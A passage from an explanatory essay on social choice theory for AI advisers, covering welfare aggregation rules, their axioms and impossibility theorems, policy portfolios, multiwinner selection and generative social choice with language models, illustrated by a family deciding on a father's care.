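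*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) uses a floor to judge language models' work in finance. It scores each output from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions and takes a weighted sum. For high-stakes regulated work, it recommends a total of at least 4.0 and no dimension below 3. With equal weights, an output with six scores of 5 and one of 0 would average 4.29, which meets the first requirement but not the second. The case for a floor is even stronger when the 0 comes from a person rather than a criterion.

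Another way to combine the two aims is to give the minimum a weight of $\lambda$ and the average a weight of $1-\lambda$, then add them. A gets $6-4\lambda$ and B gets about $5.67-0.67\lambda$, so B overtakes A once the minimum has more than a tenth of the weight. This rule has no sudden cut-off, but a large enough gain for other people can still justify any loss.

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) describes a rule that, for two people, adds their scores if the scores differ by at least $\Delta$ and otherwise uses the lower one. Hooker and Williams's 2012 version for larger groups amounts to raising every score that is less than $\Delta$ above the lowest to exactly $\Delta$ above it, then adding the scores. In the family's case, B scores higher than A when $\Delta$ exceeds 1.

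This can penalise equality in a group of three. With $\Delta=3$, scores of (0, 2, 4) become 3, 3 and 4, for a total of 10, while the more equal (0, 3, 3) becomes 3, 3 and 3, for a total of 9. The rule treats everyone within $\Delta$ of the worst off the same, so the second person's extra point doesn't make up for the third person's loss.

### Covering a whole family of rules

Each of these rules has a parameter that somebody must set. Instead of choosing one setting, they can compute a small portfolio of options that contains a nearly optimal one for every setting. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) does this for power means with exponents from −∞ to 1, the range from maximin to maxsum. The options are a learning system's policies, and a portfolio is $\alpha$-approximate if, for every exponent in the range, it includes a policy that achieves at least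 a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible value.

The method relies on the fact that a power mean never falls as its exponent rises:

1. Start at a very low exponent, $-\ln N/\ln(1/\alpha)$ for $N$ stakeholders, and find the best policy there. This policy is good enough for every lower exponent too. With three stakeholders and $\alpha=0.9$, the starting point is about −10.4.
2. Search upwards for an exponent up to which this policy is certain to remain good enough.
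3. Find the best policy at the new exponent, add it to the portfolio and repeat until the search reaches 1.

The family's table shows why a few options are enough. B's lowest score is 5, so every power mean of its scores is at least 5. No option's average exceeds 6, so no option's power mean exceeds 6 under any rule from maximin to maxsum. B therefore achieves at least 5/6 of the best value, about 83%, under each of these rules. The actual minimum is 94%, and adding A to the portfolio raises it to 100%. Extending the range to the maximum-score rule would mean adding C as well.

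In general, the portfolio needs a new policy only after the best achievable value has risen by a certain factor. If rewards lie between $L$ and $U$, with $\kappa=U/L$, Kim and colleagues prove that the number of policies is

$$O\!\left(\frac{\ln\kappa}{\ln(1/\alpha)}\right)$$

where $O$ means "at most a constant multiple of". For rewards from 1 to 10 and $\alpha=0.9$, the fraction is about 22. It doesn't depend on the number of stakeholders. However, the rewards must be strictly positive, and the bound becomes useless as the lowest possible reward approaches zero.

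In Kim and colleagues' tests, portfolios of at most ten policies came close to the best value at every exponent. In a simulation of aid after a natural disaster, with 12 groups of neighbourhoods as the stakeholders, one policy achieved at least 71% of the best value at every exponent, two achieved 90% and four achieved 99.8%, compared with 61% for four policies picked at random. For a maternal health programme in India, in which health workers can telephone only a few mothers each week, two policies were enough for 98%. Finding the portfolios can take a lot of computation. The largest one for the health programme took 69 optimisations, though a quicker method reached 99% with seven.

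*Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2025) proves a similar result for costs, such as the distances that different groups travel to a pharmacy. Take any family of rules that runs steadily from the total cost to the largest single cost. Given a method that can solve the problem for each rule, a portfolio of $O(\log N/\varepsilon)$ solutions contains, for every rule in the family, one within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the best. A planner can then compare a few maps of pharmacy locations instead of debating which exponent to use.

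The size of the portfolio depends heavily on the family of rules. An ordered weighted average of costs with the heaviest weights on the largest costs is a mixture of simpler totals, such as the largest cost alone or the sum of the two largest. A single solution that is nearly optimal for each of these totals is therefore nearly optimal for every mixture. A portfolio that covers all the totals may still not cover every mixture, because different solutions may cover different totals. *Balancing Notions of Equity* (2023) constructs scheduling problems in which two solutions cover all the simple totals to within a constant factor, while the number needed to cover the mixtures keeps growing with the number of machines.

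Weights on individual people are harder still to cover. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, build portfolios of language models for every weighting of $d$ reward functions, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The same mathematics would apply if each function represented a stakeholder. Their method, PALM, guarantees a portfolio no larger than

$$d\left(2+\frac{6}{\mu}\ln\frac{1}{\nu}\right)^{d-1}$$

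where $\mu$ and $\nu$ control the proportional and absolute errors allowed. With three reward functions, $\mu=0.1$ and $\nu=0.01$, this permits about 232,000 models. The largest portfolios in the experiments had between three and six, so the guarantee is far more pessimistic than the results. For a test with four reward functions, PALM started from 14,911 possible weightings, optimised a model for 11 or 12 of them and kept five.

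PALM also avoids near-duplicate answers, which evenly spaced weights can produce. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the model with equal weights on two rewards gave almost the same answer as a model trained on one reward alone. PALM chose weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, which produced a clearly different answer.

A portfolio for weighted sums can still omit every compromise. Gupta and colleagues give the example of two people dividing a fixed cost. No division is Pareto-dominated, yet the two divisions in which one person pays everything are enough for every weighted sum. An adviser that showed a family only those two would satisfy the guarantee but leave out an equal split.

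*Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) presents portfolios as a way for human decision-makers to see the trade-offs before committing to one definition of social welfare. Somebody still has to choose from the portfolio. Its guarantee applies to the value of each rule, and that value can hide large differences between people. For example, B achieves 94% of the best total for the family, but the user's score is 5 under B and 8 under A.

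## The axioms that separate the rules

A portfolio only postpones the choice of a rule, and anyone can invent another rule with another parameter. Social choice theorists narrow the field by stating conditions that a good rule should meet, called axioms, and proving which rules meet them. If exactly one rule does, the result is a characterisation theorem. An early example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is Kenneth May's 1952 theorem about votes between two options. Majority rule is the only rule that accepts every pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never turns against an option that gains votes. (If the options were level, the gain must break the tie.)

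Choosing among more options by score calls for other conditions, and no rule meets all the ones that theorists have found attractive.

### The conditions

The theorems concern rules that rank all the options instead of only picking a winner. *Ordering* requires the ranking to compare every pair of options, with ties allowed, and to be transitive, so that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. *Unrestricted domain* requires the rule to work for any score table.

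*Anonymity* requires the ranking to depend only on the scores, not on who gave them. If the user and her brother exchanged all their scores, maxsum would still pick A, in which the father moves in with the user. The weighted sum that counts the brother's scores double would switch from D to A, so it violates anonymity.

*Weak Pareto* requires a rule to rank one option above another if everyone scores it higher. *Strong Pareto* requires this even if only one person scores it higher, as long as nobody scores it lower. Maximin and the maximum-score rule fail strong Pareto because each can rank two such options equally.

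*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the ranking of two options to depend only on people's evaluations of those two. The Borda count violates this condition. In the family's rankings, A and B tie on five points. Suppose the user moves the residential home from first place to second, behind A. A now has six points and B still has five, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Adding normalised scores also violates the condition, which is why a hopeless option could put B ahead of A in the earlier example.

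*Separability* requires that people who are indifferent between all the options have no influence on the ranking. Suppose a cousin abroad gives every option the same score. Under maximin, B still wins if that score is 10, but all the options tie if it is 1, because 1 is then every option's lowest score. Under the maximum-score rule, all the options tie if the cousin's score is 10. Under maxsum, the cousin's score raises every total by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change.

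The maximum-score rule violates the *Pigou–Dalton condition*, which requires that a transfer of points that narrows the gap between two people never makes an option worse. A weighted sum can also violate it. If the brother counts double, moving two points from him to the father under option D changes the scores from (3, 4, 9) to (3, 6, 7) and lowers the weighted score from 6.25 to 5.75.

*Hammond's equity condition*, the idea behind leximin, goes much further, because it applies even when the better-off person's loss exceeds the worse-off person's gain. For example, it requires (4, 3, 5) to rank at least as high as (4, 2, 9), because the second person is worse off than the third under both options and does better under the first. Maxsum and the Nash product both rank the second option higher, by 15 to 12 and 72 to 60. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal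 comparability*, call the condition controversial because it applies however small the worse-off person's gain is.

Finally, *continuity* rules out abrupt reversals in ranking. Leximin violates it, because it ranks (5.01, 6) above (5, 10), and would do so however slightly the first option's lowest score exceeded 5, but ranks (5, 10) above (5, 6).

| Condition | Weighted sum | Maxsum | Maximin | Leximin | Maximum-score | Nash product |
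|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak Pareto | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong Pareto | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Independence | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Separability | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Pigou–Dalton | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Hammond's equity | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Continuity | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
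| Same ranking if one person's scores all rise by a constant | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Same ranking if one increasing function rescales everyone's scores | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

The table's entries apply to a weighted sum with positive, unequal weights and to a product of positive scores with a fixed zero. A product of gains over a fallback that people also score violates independence, because their scores for the fallback affect how A compares with B.

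### Arrow's theorem

Suppose people only rank the options. Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least two people and three options, no rule meets all five of these conditions:

- unrestricted domain
- ordering
- weak Pareto
- independence of irrelevant alternatives
- no dictator, meaning nobody whose strict preferences always decide the group's ranking, whatever the others prefer.

Familiar voting methods each violate one of these axioms. The Borda count violates independence, and pairwise majority voting violates ordering, as in the family's cycle among A, B and C.

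An adviser that needs only a winner, not a full ordering, gains little from keeping transitivity for strict preferences and dropping it for ties. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that the rules that remain are oligarchies, in which every member of some group can block a ranking they oppose. If the group is the whole family, options tie whenever the members disagree about them, so A, B, C and D all tie.

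Restricting the domain can work better. If the family were deciding only how many hours of paid care to buy, each person would probably have an ideal number and like other numbers less the further they were from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then produces no cycles. With an odd number of people, the median person's ideal beats every other number. The four options in the care example can't be ordered on a single scale like this.

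Sen showed in 1970 that scores of how strongly people feel don't avoid Arrow's theorem if each person's scores are on a private scale. Under independence, a rule comparing A with B can use only each person's scores for those two options. The user's are 8 and 5. Dividing all her scores by three and adding 16/3 turns these into 8 and 7, which carry the same information on a private scale. The rule therefore can't use the size of the gap between her scores, only which option she scored higher. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, explain that comparing the sizes of one person's gains takes at least three scores. With only two, the rule can use only rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies.

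In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if anonymity is required on private scales, a ranking based only on the scores must treat all options as equally good.

### How comparability opens a way out

The survey's proof of Sen's result also shows where comparability helps. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. If the scores are on private scales, adding a constant to one person's scores must not change the ranking. Together with Arrow's conditions other than the ban on dictators, this leaves only weighted sums, in which some weights may be zero. (The sums decide every comparison except ties.)
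2. Multiplying one person's scores by a positive number must not change the ranking either.
3. Suppose the weights are equal. Moving from B to A gains the user and the father four points between them and costs the brother three, so A ranks higher. Doubling the brother's scores raises his loss to six, and B ranks higher. The rule has violated the second requirement.
4. The same contradiction arises for any weights if at least two people's are positive. Only one person can therefore have a positive weight, and that person is a dictator.

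If the scores share a unit, we can't double the brother's scores without doubling everyone else's. The second requirement therefore no longer applies, which removes the contradiction and allows any set of weights again.

Comparable levels help in a different way, by allowing a rule to refer to "whoever has the lowest score" without naming anyone. The 1977 paper describes leximin as a dictatorship of a rank, because the lowest-scoring position at which two options differ determines the choice between them. This may still be too much power for one position, though different people can occupy it.

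Even a shared zero is enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a head-count rule, which ranks an option higher if it leaves fewer people below a fixed line and lets one chosen person break ties. If the family set the line at 3, agreeing that any lower score was unbearable, A and C would each leave one person below it. B and D would leave nobody below it, and B would win if the father broke the tie. The rule is crude because it ignores how far below the line anyone falls.

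*Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* calls richer, comparable information the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem. It is also the most natural escape for an adviser that already asks for scores, but the common scale is hard to justify.

### The premises that give maxsum

The 1977 paper proves that, with at least three options, maxsum is the only rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, ordering, independence, strong Pareto and anonymity when differences between scores are comparable across people but levels are not. This comparability condition means that the ranking stays the same if a constant is added to each person's scores, even if the constant differs between people, or if everyone's scores are multiplied by the same positive number.

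The proof adapts an argument that John Milnor made about decisions under uncertainty. It can show, for example, that A, with scores of (8, 8, 2), must tie with an imaginary option scored (6, 6, 6):

| Step | A | Imaginary option |
|---|---|---|
| Sort each set of scores | (2, 8, 8) | (6, 6, 6) |
| Subtract the lower score in each position from both | (0, 2, 2) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Sort again | (0, 2, 2) | (0, 0, 4) |
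| Subtract again | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Sort again | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |

Sorting an option's scores doesn't change how it ranks because, given the other conditions, anonymity makes an option equally good no matter who holds which score. Nor does it change the ranking to subtract the same constant from one person's scores for both options. The two sets of scores end up identical, so the original options tie. Any two options with the same total tie for the same reason.

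Raising each of B's scores by a third of a point brings its total from 17 to 18, the same as A's. This improved version of B ties with A and, by the Pareto axiom, ranks above the original B, so A also ranks above the original B.

Someone who cares about inequality should object to the subtraction. Under A, one person starts with 2 and the others with 8, and two rounds of subtraction remove that information. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that the lack of concern for how scores are distributed is built into the comparability assumption. The theorem therefore can't persuade anyone who thinks the brother's low level is itself a reason to avoid A.

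If continuity replaces anonymity, the only rules that satisfy the axioms are weighted sums with positive weights. A similar theorem characterizes the Nash product for positive scores. It assumes continuity, strong Pareto and anonymity, and requires the ranking to stay the same when one person's scores are multiplied by a positive constant. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into an addition and the product into a sum, so the theorem for sums carries over.

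### The premises that give leximin

Characterising leximin requires no assumption about which comparisons are meaningful if Hammond's equity condition is assumed. The 1977 paper shows that leximin is the only rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, ordering, independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and a strict form of Hammond's condition, under which the option that is better for the worse-off person always ranks higher. The proof comes from a 1976 paper by Hammond. Hammond's own condition requires only that this option rank at least as high, but adding strong Pareto makes the ranking strict.

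Hammond's condition concerns conflicts between two people, which makes it look modest. Repeated use makes it extreme. Take Harsanyi's objection again, with A at (10, 10, 4.9) and B at (5, 7, 5):

1. Lower the user's score from 10 to 5 and raise the brother's from 4.9 to 4.93. He was worse off than she was and still is, so (5, 10, 4.93) ranks above A.
2. Lower the father's score from 10 to 7 and raise the brother's to 4.96. For the same reason, (5, 7, 4.96) ranks higher still.
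3. B gives the brother 5 and leaves the others unchanged, so it ranks above that by strong Pareto.

B therefore ranks above A. With a thousand relatives instead of two, the brother's tenth of a point could be divided into a thousand smaller gains, each enough to justify a loss to a different relative. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) proves the general result that, given independence and an unrestricted domain, a rule that follows leximin in every two-person conflict must follow it in all conflicts. Anyone who accepts the two-person condition but not this consequence has to reject one of the other premises.

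The Pareto axiom is also essential, because Hammond's principle alone doesn't prevent levelling down. Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes (2017) report in *Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities* that the principle leads to leximin if a rise in anyone's score counts as an improvement. If a fall counts as an improvement instead, it leads to a different rule they call antileximax.

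Another derivation of leximin starts from comparable levels, meaning that a rule may compare who is better off but not the sizes of gains and losses. Moving two people from (2, 9) to (3, 5) helps the worse-off person a little and hurts the other a lot. Moving them from (1, 10) to (9, 9.5) helps the worse-off person a lot and hurts the other a little. The four numbers come in the same order in both cases, so an increasing function can turn one case into the other, and the rule must treat them alike.

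If such a rule satisfies independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and separability, it must either side with the worse-off person in every two-person conflict or side with the better-off person in every one. Always siding with the better-off person gives *leximax*, which compares the highest scores first, then the second-highest, and so on. Excluding leximax is then enough to leave only leximin.

### Maxsum or leximin

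An adviser might reasonably believe that both levels and differences are comparable. In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers asked which other rules would then meet the conditions that maxsum and leximin share. Deschamps and Gevers answered in 1978 that there are none, apart from different ways of breaking ties. For three or more people, their premises are:

- unrestricted domain, ordering, independence, strong Pareto, anonymity and separability
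- the same ranking whenever everyone's scores undergo the same change of unit and zero
- minimal equity, which requires that the person who will be best off anyway doesn't always get their way.

The only rules left are leximin and rules that agree with maxsum whenever totals differ. In the care example, this leaves two possible choices, A under maxsum and B under leximin.

Each of the rules in between violates a premise. Maximin fails strong Pareto and separability. The power means between maxsum and maximin, including the geometric mean, need a zero with a fixed meaning, and so does a total with a floor. If the family can agree on such a zero, it has a good reason to reject the premise about changing the zero and can use these rules.

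A generalised Gini index violates separability. Suppose the index gives weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to the lowest, middle and highest scores. Two people score one option (4, 4) and another (1, 9), and a third person gives both options the same score. If that score is 0, the first option ranks higher, by 2 to about 1.83. If it is 10, the second ranks higher, by about 5.17 to 5. An egalitarian might defend this, because the third person's score determines whether the person with a score of 1 is the worst off of the three.

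However, separability makes advising easier, because an adviser can leave out everyone who is indifferent between the options without finding out how well their lives are going. Without separability, the recommendation about the father's care could depend on how well a cousin's life is going, even if the cousin is indifferent between the options.

### What the theorems settle

The 1977 characterisations of maxsum and leximin differ in a single premise, about which comparisons the rule may use. Supporters of the two rules can therefore agree on most of the conditions and debate that premise instead of the rules themselves.

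The data do not settle whether to add the scores, which requires measurable differences, or use leximin, which requires only measurable levels, because ignoring a comparison can be a moral choice as well as a limit of the data. An adviser may know that the brother is at 2 and his sister at 8, and a believer in maxsum will still tell it to disregard this. D'Aspremont and Gevers doubted that leximin had any real advantage in needing less information. They thought that once a planner can compare people at all, the natural assumption is that both levels and differences are comparable, which allows either rule.

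A theorem is also only as persuasive as its premises. The survey cites a proof that maxsum follows from strong Pareto and "incremental equity", under which moving any number of points between any two people leaves an option just as good. The proof is correct, but nobody who doubted maxsum would accept that condition. According to the survey, the theory "cannot prescribe any complete ready-made recipe". But someone who rejects both A's neglect of the brother and leximin's absolute priority can use it to see which premise they must give up.

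### Where advice differs from the theory

d’Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, argues that each application of social choice theory needs axioms of its own. An unrestricted domain already assumes something about the options. If they are ways of dividing a fixed income, for instance, it may be unreasonable to allow for a person whose score falls as their share rises.

The proofs also depend on options that nobody could offer. No care plan has scores of (6, 6, 6), and a family making one decision may not care how its rule would treat such a plan. An AI adviser that answers many families has more reason to care, because it will handle a wide range of score tables and people may expect it to treat them consistently.

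Independence and strong Pareto together make everything about an option irrelevant except its scores. Suppose two plans both score (5, 7, 5), but one requires the user to break a promise she made to her father, which he has forgotten. A rule that meets the conditions must rank the plans equally. To count the broken promise against that plan, an adviser has to remove the plan before applying the rule or use a rule that isn't based on scores alone.

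The theory takes the list of options as given, whereas an adviser generates it. A rule that meets independence gives some protection, since adding an option can't reverse the ranking of A and B, but it doesn't determine which options the adviser should generate. In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) model a system with a potentially infinite set of options, where each situation presents only a few. They suggest that designers could cite a voting rule's properties as reasons for a system's decisions.

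In their model, many well-known rules pick the same option and remain consistent from one short list to another. But the model treats people's utilities for each option as independent draws from a standard distribution, such as the normal. That assumption suits a large population whose opinions vary around a typical value better than it suits a father and daughter with opposed interests.

A system that learns from examples must also judge options that nobody has evaluated. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the standard way of fitting a reward model can violate even weak Pareto when the reward is a weighted sum of a reply's features. The fitted model can rank one reply above another even though everyone prefers the second.

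In their example, a larger and a smaller group disagree about almost everything, but everyone prefers one reply to a near copy of it. The larger group's views about other replies give the first feature a large positive weight. The reply that everyone prefers has slightly less of that feature, so the model ranks it below the copy. This happens because the reward function is restricted to a few weighted features. When it can take any form, the standard method respects unanimous preferences. Ge, Halpern and colleagues construct another rule that satisfies Pareto under the same restriction.

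If stakeholders' scores are comparable, a simpler repair is to add them. Suppose each stakeholder's reward function is a weighted sum of the same features. The total of these functions is also a weighted sum of those features, and it ranks one reply above another whenever all the stakeholders' functions do.

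## Choosing a set of advice instead of one option

The conditions in the last section are for comparing one option with another, but an adviser often replies with a short list. A ranking of the options isn't enough to choose that list, because the value of a list depends on the combination of options in it. Two good plans that both suit the user and her father may make a worse pair than one good plan and a weaker one that suits her brother.

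An adviser can build a list by scoring each option singly and taking the $k$ highest. Or it can score each possible set as a whole and take the best set, which requires every stakeholder to have a score for the set. The usual choice is the best-member score, the stakeholder's score for whichever member they like most:

$$s_i(S)=\max_{a\in S}s_i(a)$$

The adviser then combines these scores with a sum or a minimum, as it would for single options. The set is meant to include a good option for every person, unlike the portfolios described earlier, which are meant to include one for every rule.

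### Six pairs from four options

When the options are ranked individually, the family's two best are A and B by total score, B and D by lowest score, and C and D by highest score. The best-member scores for all six pairs are below.

| Pair | User | Father | Brother | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 8 | 5 | 21 | 5 |
| A, C | 10 | 8 | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| A, D | 8 | 8 | 9 | **25** | **8** |
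| B, C | 10 | 7 | 5 | 22 | 5 |
| B, D | 5 | 7 | 9 | 21 | 5 |
| C, D | 10 | 4 | 9 | 23 | 4 |

The sum and the minimum both pick {A, D}, in which the father moves in with either the user or the brother. None of the three single-option rankings produces this pair. A and B have the two highest totals, yet together they tie for the lowest sum, because B improves on A only for the brother, and only by three points. D has a lower total than B but gives the brother seven points more than A does. (Scoring sets does little for the maximum-score rule, since every pair that contains C ties at 10.)

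The sum and the minimum can also disagree about sets. Suppose five stakeholders score three options, and the adviser may list two.

| Option or pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| P, Q | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | **40** | 0 |
| P, R | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 34 | **4** |
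| Q, R | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 32 | 3 |

The three options have the same total score. Among the pairs, the sum rule selects {P, Q}, which gives stakeholder 5 nothing. The minimum rule selects {P, R}, which raises stakeholder 5's score by six points compared with {P, Q} but lowers those of stakeholders 3 and 4 by six points each. Listing all three options would end the conflict. A longer list can never lower a best-member score, so the reason for keeping a list short has to come from outside the formula, usually from how much a person is willing to read.

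### The Chamberlin–Courant rule

The Chamberlin–Courant rule takes each stakeholder's score for their favorite option in a set and picks the set where these scores have the largest sum. John Chamberlin and Paul Courant proposed it in 1983 for electing representative committees, as *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Tree* (2020) recounts. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains that each voter is represented by the committee member they prefer most, and their satisfaction is how much they like that member. The version that uses the minimum instead of the sum dates from 2013 and ranks committees by the satisfaction of their worst-represented voter.

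Finding the best set can be hard. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten statements from a hundred. The problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that always finds the best set in a reasonable time as the problem gets larger. According to *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* (2022), it is NP-hard even when voters only mark each option as acceptable or not.

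The standard shortcut is a greedy algorithm, which starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the option that raises the total most. For the family, it first adds A, which contributes 18 points. Adding D then raises the total by seven, compared with four for C and three for B, so the algorithm finds {A, D}. Choosing ten statements from a hundred this way takes 955 comparisons.

*Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints* (2017) guarantees that the greedy total is at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible total. The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, which means that an option never adds more to a list than it would add to a shorter list contained in it. For example, C adds four points to a list that contains only A, but two points to a list that contains A and D. For scores in general, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless P = NP.

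The greedy algorithm goes wrong when it starts with a compromise that the best list would leave out. If two people score X at (10, 0), Y at (0, 10) and Z at (6, 6), it picks Z first and ends with a two-option list that has 16 points, while {X, Y} has 20. When Borda points replace scores, *Optimal Algorithms for Multiwinner Elections and the Chamberlin-Courant Rule* (2021) proves that a greedy list of $k$ options gets at least $1-2/(k+1)$ of the best list's total. This guarantee is above 63% for lists of five or more and reaches 80% at nine.

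No such guarantee covers the minimum, as the family's table shows. A greedy search for the highest minimum starts with B, the best compromise, which has a minimum of 5. Adding any one of A, C or D leaves the minimum at 5, because each helps only some of the family. The search never finds {A, D}, which has a minimum of 8.

An adviser to one family can ignore most of this, because twenty options contain only 1,140 sets of three and a computer can check them all immediately. Some larger problems are also easy. When the options lie along a line, as in the earlier example of hours of paid care, an exact method finds the best set quickly.

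### Why top-k lists repeat themselves

Near-copies of a good option get nearly the same scores, so they rank together at the top. If the adviser lists two versions of A, each has a total of 18 and they become the top two. The pair's best-member total is also 18, because no stakeholder scores the second version higher than the first. This is likely with language models, which can reword one idea many times.

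Removing options with similar wording only partly prevents repetition. Moving the father into the user's spare room and building him an annexe in her garden sound like different plans, but they may please and displease the same people. Best-member scoring detects this repetition from the stakeholders' scores. *Lark* states the goal of finding a set of strategies that satisfies the stakeholders collectively, but its Borda count scores each strategy separately, so it can easily miss the repetition.

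Rankings of language models have the same weakness. LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers, combines the comparisons into one quality score per model. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues imagine that 60% of users rank six models from *a* to *f* and 40% rank them in reverse. The top three are *a*, *b* and *c*, which are the three models the minority likes least. Haghtalab and colleagues also construct a second population with the same percentages for every pair of models, but in which everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. Because the percentages are the same, an adviser needs to know which scores come from the same person to tell the two populations apart.

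Their remedy is local stability. A list of $k$ options is locally stable if, for every option left off the list, at most a fraction $1/k$ of the users prefer it to everything on the list. In the example, the top three fail this test because 40% of users, more than one third, prefer *f* to all of them. The family's {B, D}, the top two by lowest score, also fails, because the user and the father both prefer A to B and to D.

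In a simulation that built groups of users from LMArena's data, the standard ranking failed the test for lists of four and five when users within each group largely agreed. It passed when they differed widely, because no large faction shared a complaint. Haghtalab and colleagues designed two ranking methods that passed at every list length.

### Space in proportion to numbers

A list that covers every view can misrepresent how common each view is. Suppose nine relatives want care at home and one wants a residential home. If each person scores a list by the statement they like best, a list with one statement for each view gets a perfect score from everyone, so it does as well as possible whether the scores are combined by sum or by minimum. But a reader could think the family is evenly split. Proportional representation instead aims for a tenth of the people to control about a tenth of the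 list.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, turn this aim into a condition called balanced justified representation. For $n$ people and $k$ statements, there must be a way to match each statement with about $n/k$ people that leaves no group with a justified complaint. A group has such a complaint if:

- it contains at least $n/k$ people
- all of them would rate some other statement at a level $\theta$ or higher
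- all of them rate their own matched statement below $\theta$.

This condition protects groups but not individuals. In the five-person example, {P, Q} meets the condition even though stakeholder 5 scores both options at 0, because a complaint requires at least three people. Proportionality therefore suits a summary of public opinion better than a family decision where the only person who objects is the father who would have to move.

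A proportional list also preserves disagreement that other tools are meant to overcome. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) discusses such lists alongside the Habermas Machine, which is meant to produce a single joint statement, and the platforms Polis and Remesh, whose participants rate each other's short statements. For cases where a group needs one shared text, *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test based on the proportional veto core, in which a subgroup's power to block possible statements grows with its share of the population.

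### Writing the list with a language model

Fish and colleagues use a language model to write statements that no participant has submitted. Their process builds the list one statement at a time:

1. Among the people not yet matched, find a statement that some group of $n/k$ people would rate highly, making the lowest rating in the group as high as possible.
2. Add the statement, match it with the $n/k$ people who rate it highest, and set them aside.
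3. Repeat with the remaining people until the list has $k$ statements.

The process applies maximin within each group, but the group can leave out anyone who dislikes the statement. No large enough group can all complain about a missing statement. Suppose every member of such a group would rate a missing statement at $\theta$ or higher. When the process set aside the first of these members, the whole group was still available, so the process could have chosen the missing statement. It chose one whose lowest rating was at least as high, so that member rates their own statement at $\theta$ or higher and has no complaint.

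The process uses the model to predict one person's rating of a new statement (a discriminative query) and to write the best statement for a group (a generative query). If the model answers both kinds of query perfectly, the guarantee covers every statement anyone could write.

Models can read only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues prove that if each generative query can include at most an eighth of the participants, the number of queries may have to grow exponentially. But their proof relies on contrived opinions, where almost any random group of people has a separate statement that would please it. If opinions have limited complexity, random samples of participants are enough, and the sample size doesn't depend on the number of participants.

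In August 2024 the researchers tried the process on abortion policy. A sample of 100 US residents explained their views in writing and rated five example statements from 0 ("very poorly" captures my view) to 6 ("exceptionally"). Given a person's other answers, GPT-4o predicted a held-out rating with an average error of 0.93. When two ratings differed, it correctly predicted which was higher 86.7% of the time. It was poor at finding groups that could agree, so the researchers found the groups by clustering and had the model write statements for them.

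The process produced five statements: three in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort but supported legal abortion in cases of hardship. For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o everyone's written answers and asked it directly for a representative list. A new sample of 100 people rated both lists, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating.

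| Result | Process | Direct request |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the matched statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group preferring a statement from the other list | 5 | 9 |

The last row shows how many people share a complaint of the kind defined above. It would take 20 to break the condition. Both lists did well, and the elaborate process scored only 0.16 points higher than a single request. The evidence for using a list at all is stronger. Ratings averaged only 2.74 across all ten statements, so people who felt excellently represented by one statement disliked many of the others.

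### Word limits and imperfect answers

The original guarantee assumes that the model makes no mistakes, and it fixes the number of statements but not their length. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) changes both assumptions. It sets a budget of words, which the participants share equally. With 80 people and 160 words, each person controls two words, so a statement of 30 words needs 15 supporters. The number of statements is not fixed in advance, and a common view can have a longer statement.

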